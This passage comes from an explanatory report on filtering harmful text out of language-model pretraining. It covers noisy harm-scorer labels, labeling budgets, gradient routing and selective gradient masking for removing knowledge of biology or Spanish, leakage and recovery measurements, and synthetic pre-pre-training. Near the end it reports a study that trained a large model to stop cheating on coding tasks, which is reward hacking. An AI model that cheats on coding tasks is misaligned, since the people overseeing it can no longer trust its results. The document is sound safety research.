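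Rathi and Radford don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a document contains hundreds of tokens, so the token scorer had far more examples to average out the weak scorer's mistakes. Whatever the reason, a developer who has only document labels could give each document's label to its tokens and train a token scorer on them. However, the evidence comes from medical vocabulary, which is often recognizable from a phrase. The method could work less well for other kinds of harm, such as threats or misleading arguments, which may depend on a whole paragraph.

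A smaller scorer can be more accurate than a larger one. A general-purpose model with 395 million parameters reached an F1 of 0.81 on web text, while a pair of models with 61 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left, reached 0.88 after pretraining on educational web pages. Reading in both directions helps because the words after "virus" may show whether it infects people or computers. Rathi and Radford trained only a simple linear classifier on top of these models, partly because retraining the whole model might have taught it the mistakes in the labels.

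### Spending a fixed labeling budget

No study has compared these remedies under the same labeling budget, so any order of priority is a judgment. With 10,000 human labels, a reasonable plan would be:

1. **Audit the corpus (4,000 labels).** These labels show whether misses or false alarms are the main problem and where they cluster. The developer can use them again for recalibration.
2. **Recheck flagged labels in the scorer's training sample (500 labels).** Confident learning finds candidates without human work, and each correction improves every later version of the scorer.
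3. **Label the groups where errors cluster (2,500 labels).** Relabeling all 600 texts about sex education would correct 500 mistakes. Relabeling 600 random texts from the same sample of 10,000 would include only about 36 on that topic and correct about 30 of the 500.
4. **Label documents on which scorers disagree, and documents near the cutoff (1,000 labels).** The developer can use these to choose between a union, an average and a second pass. A random share should come from documents on which the scorers agree, because shared errors don't show up as disagreement.
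5. **Audit again with a new random sample (2,000 labels).** The developer has already used the earlier labels to adjust the scorer, so testing it on them would make it look more accurate than it is.

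## Training methods that limit the damage from missed documents

Even a good scorer misses some harmful documents. A developer can change training so that the final model keeps less of what it learned from them. The main approach is to confine harmful knowledge to a small part of the network and delete that part after training.

### Reserving part of the network

For each text, training computes a gradient, which is used to change every parameter in the network to predict that text better. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed blocking some of these changes according to the text's label. Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking.

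In each layer, they reserve a few parameters for the forget set. In a model with 64 million parameters, these were one of the 32 attention heads (which bring in information from earlier words) and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units that process each position. Training then treats each text according to its label:

- **Labeled harmful:** the whole network predicts the text, but only the reserved parameters change.
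- **Labeled harmless:** the reserved parameters are set to zero while the model predicts the text, so only the rest of the network changes.
- **Unlabeled:** training proceeds as usual, and every parameter can change.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the network can still handle ordinary text because training on the labeled harmless texts taught it to work without them.

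The unlabeled class is for documents whose label is uncertain, and harmful documents that the scorer misses should end up there. Documents in this class can change the whole network, but the method relies on the harmful ones mostly changing the reserved part, which has already learned about the subject. A harmful document labeled harmless does more damage because it trains only the part that the developer keeps, so the harmless label needs a very strict cutoff. The harmless class needs only a small share of the corpus, about 10% in one experiment.

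Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the outputs of certain layers, which also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers and still lets some harmful text change parameters outside the reserved part of the model. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the full gradient and then discard the changes to parameters outside the reserved part. In their comparisons, this method removed more of the unwanted knowledge and did less damage to the rest.

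### Missed Spanish stories

Cloud and colleagues first tested missing labels on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its knowledge of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the data. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after brief retraining on 64 forest stories. However, the model's loss on other stories rose in proportion to the amount of text routed.

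Shilov and colleagues ran their bilingual experiment on 1.2 billion tokens of English and Spanish stories, with the Spanish stories as the forget set. They labeled a quarter of the English stories harmless and left the rest unlabeled. To simulate missed documents, they moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled class.

As the share of Spanish stories that were unlabeled grew, the loss on Spanish dropped much more slowly with masking than with filtering, so the masked model learned less Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish stories were unlabeled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter.

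Masking also made the model slightly worse at English. Its final English loss was about what the model with the 99% filter had reached 80% of the way through training. This general weakness can't explain the whole result, though, because the masked model had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model at any given English loss.

Deleting parameters can also raise the loss artificially by giving some tokens far too low a probability. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a small correction, with one number per token in the vocabulary, before measuring these losses.

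They then varied the scorer's recall and false-alarm rate together. Masking generally removed more Spanish than filtering when recall was below 100%, with the greatest advantage at a recall of 40% to 80%. Masking's extra loss on English was largest when recall was high and false alarms were few, so developers with an excellent scorer have the least reason to use masking.

With masking, a false alarm (a harmless document labeled harmful) changes only the reserved parameters, so the developer later deletes what the model learned from it. But if masking makes misses less damaging, the developer can use a stricter cutoff for the harmful label, which produces fewer false alarms.

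### How much the model learns from missed text

Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage, which is how much the remaining network learns from missed text compared with ordinary training. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They then found the amount of Spanish that gave the same loss as the masked model.

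When 20% of the Spanish stories were unlabeled, the masked model trained on 144 million missed tokens. Its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish stories were unlabeled. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns from every missed document as it does from any other training document.

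For the example corpus, suppose leakage is 2% and the developer uses the strict cutoff from the earlier discussion of penalties, with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

| Method | Missed harmful documents | Equivalent number in ordinary training | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering at the usual cutoff | 2,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 |
| Masking at the strict cutoff | 10,000 | 200 | 980 |

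On these assumptions, masking reduces the damage from both kinds of error. The model would still learn less of the harmful content with masking than with filtering, as long as leakage is below 20%. The table does not include the general loss of ability that masking causes.

Real leakage could be much higher than 2%. Spanish and English have mostly different words, so a network can easily separate them, whereas instructions for culturing a dangerous virus share most of their vocabulary with ordinary biology. The missed stories were also chosen at random, so the labeled stories covered the same subjects. Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage without correcting for implausibly low probabilities, which may have understated the masked model's ability to predict Spanish.

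Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging given the concern that missed documents do more harm in larger models. But the largest model also trained on about eight times as many stories as the smallest, so the total amount learned from missed text still increased unless leakage fell at least eightfold.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labels contained whatever errors the classifier made. Biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. The weak filter removed only these articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, where more biology is likely to appear.

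They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, the share of computation that an unfiltered model could save and still reach the same loss. A high penalty is good for biology and bad for everything else. They also trained each model further on a mixture that was half biology, and recorded how much biology text it took to match the unfiltered model:

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to recover |
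|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | about 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, so their training included more text about general subjects. The paper gives masking's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

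A 99% penalty is about a 100-fold slowdown on the compute measure that Rathi and Radford used, while a 95% penalty is about 20-fold. The difference is less certain than it looks because Shilov and colleagues derived the penalties from four unfiltered models, the smallest of which used about 1/56 of the largest one's computation. A 99% penalty corresponds to 1/100, so that estimate depends on extending the curve below the smallest model.

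Masking preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter, but much less than the weak one. Whether masking is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the remaining biology is. A 38% penalty on subjects such as medicine is substantial for a model meant to help doctors.

The recovery test shows that masking removed more than the surface behavior. A model altered after training by RMU, a method that corrupts its internal representations of the forget set, recovered after only 13 million biology tokens. But masking was not clearly more resistant to recovery than filtering. When the researchers repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, so that all the models started with the same loss on general knowledge, the masked model recovered about as quickly as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, so masking probably hid some of the knowledge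 without removing it.

A similar experiment on articles about the military and warfare showed the same pattern. All these results are loss measurements on small models, which are too weak to be tested for dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also expect that masking, like filtering, won't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

### Why missed text might change mostly the reserved part

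Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. The reserved part of the network first learns useful features, such as common Spanish words, from labeled texts. These features also help the model predict unlabeled Spanish text. That leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network changes less than it otherwise would.

If this is right, the reserved part has to be active when the model reads unlabeled text. An older design called DEMix sends each text through only one of several separate modules, so unlabeled forest stories never reach the module trained on labeled ones. In the forest experiment, DEMix removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

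Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring the size of each text's gradient relative to the size of the parameters it would change. They gave a trained masked model new stories with all masking turned off. In the reserved parameters, Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients than English ones, as absorption predicts. But in the other parameters, the relative gradients were only slightly larger for English. The researchers suggest that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

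The model in this test was trained with perfect labels, so the result shows which part of the network missed text would change once the reserved part has learned Spanish. The test doesn't cover early training, when the reserved part has learned very little and missed text could change the whole network.

In exploratory tests, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no strong separation of gradient sizes, and they call their evidence for absorption weak (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). They suggest that the reserved part may instead make the model better at predicting unwanted text, which would shrink the changes everywhere. Both absorption and this alternative would produce low leakage.

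### Larger models and narrower labels

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest pretraining test with missing labels in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a small removable module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of text, about 1% of it on these subjects, and labeled only half of the data.

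With the modules removed, the model's loss on the four subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85%, so the removable modules limited the damage from missing labels at this size too. But the model still retained a lot of knowledge of these subjects. In the main experiments, half of the labeled batches on these subjects could also change the shared part of the network, so it isn't surprising that removal was weaker than in the Wikipedia experiment.

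Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and their method performed about as well as filtering. These runs used accurate labels, so they don't show whether the method tolerates missed documents at that size.

In both the 800-million-parameter test and the bilingual one, missing labels were not concentrated on particular topics. Cloud and colleagues provide some evidence on narrower labels. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed gradients for only 20 tokens (words and word fragments) related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deletion, they repaired the model with a little ordinary web text and briefly retrained it on two biology texts. Its loss was then 0.18 higher than before deletion on biology text and 0.03 higher on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens, the increase on biology text was still 0.17.

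Labeling a few words can therefore confine some knowledge of a wider subject to the reserved part. This suggests that masking could help with systematic misses, as long as the missed documents resemble some that the scorer catches. If the scorer misses every document on a subject unrelated to those it catches, the reserved part has no features to absorb that subject.

Ward and colleagues tested a related method on a much larger model (32 billion parameters), but during fine-tuning. They labeled a random 20% of the examples of cheating on coding tasks. The resulting model never cheated, even when a prompt encouraged it to. Without that prompt, most methods produced models that cheated at similarly low rates. Each result comes from a single training run.

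### Preparing a model for meaningless text

Synthetic pre-pre-training addresses the gibberish that a quality filter misses. Guo and colleagues first train a model on 65 million tokens generated by 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights, then pretrain it on web text as usual. The generated sequences look like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones, so a model can learn to predict them to some extent.

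In tests of the method, random tokens replaced some of the web text. When 15% of the text was random, a prepared model with a billion parameters reached the ordinary model's final loss with 49% fewer tokens of web text. Preparation also helped models with 160 million parameters on web text without added noise, so part of the benefit is a general head start. But the advantage grew with the amount of added noise, and it was larger on naturally noisy web pages than on cleaner ones.

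Starting with independent random tokens gave almost no benefit, so extra training steps alone don't explain the result. During pretraining, the prepared models gradually gave less weight to earlier random tokens when processing later ones. This fits the earlier suspicion that ordinary models waste training on learning to predict noise from noise.

There is no reason to expect the same protection against harmful documents, because they are coherent text that a model can learn a lot from. If the preparation helps a model learn from fewer tokens, it could even help the model learn more from weapons instructions that a harm filter misses. Guo and colleagues didn't test this.
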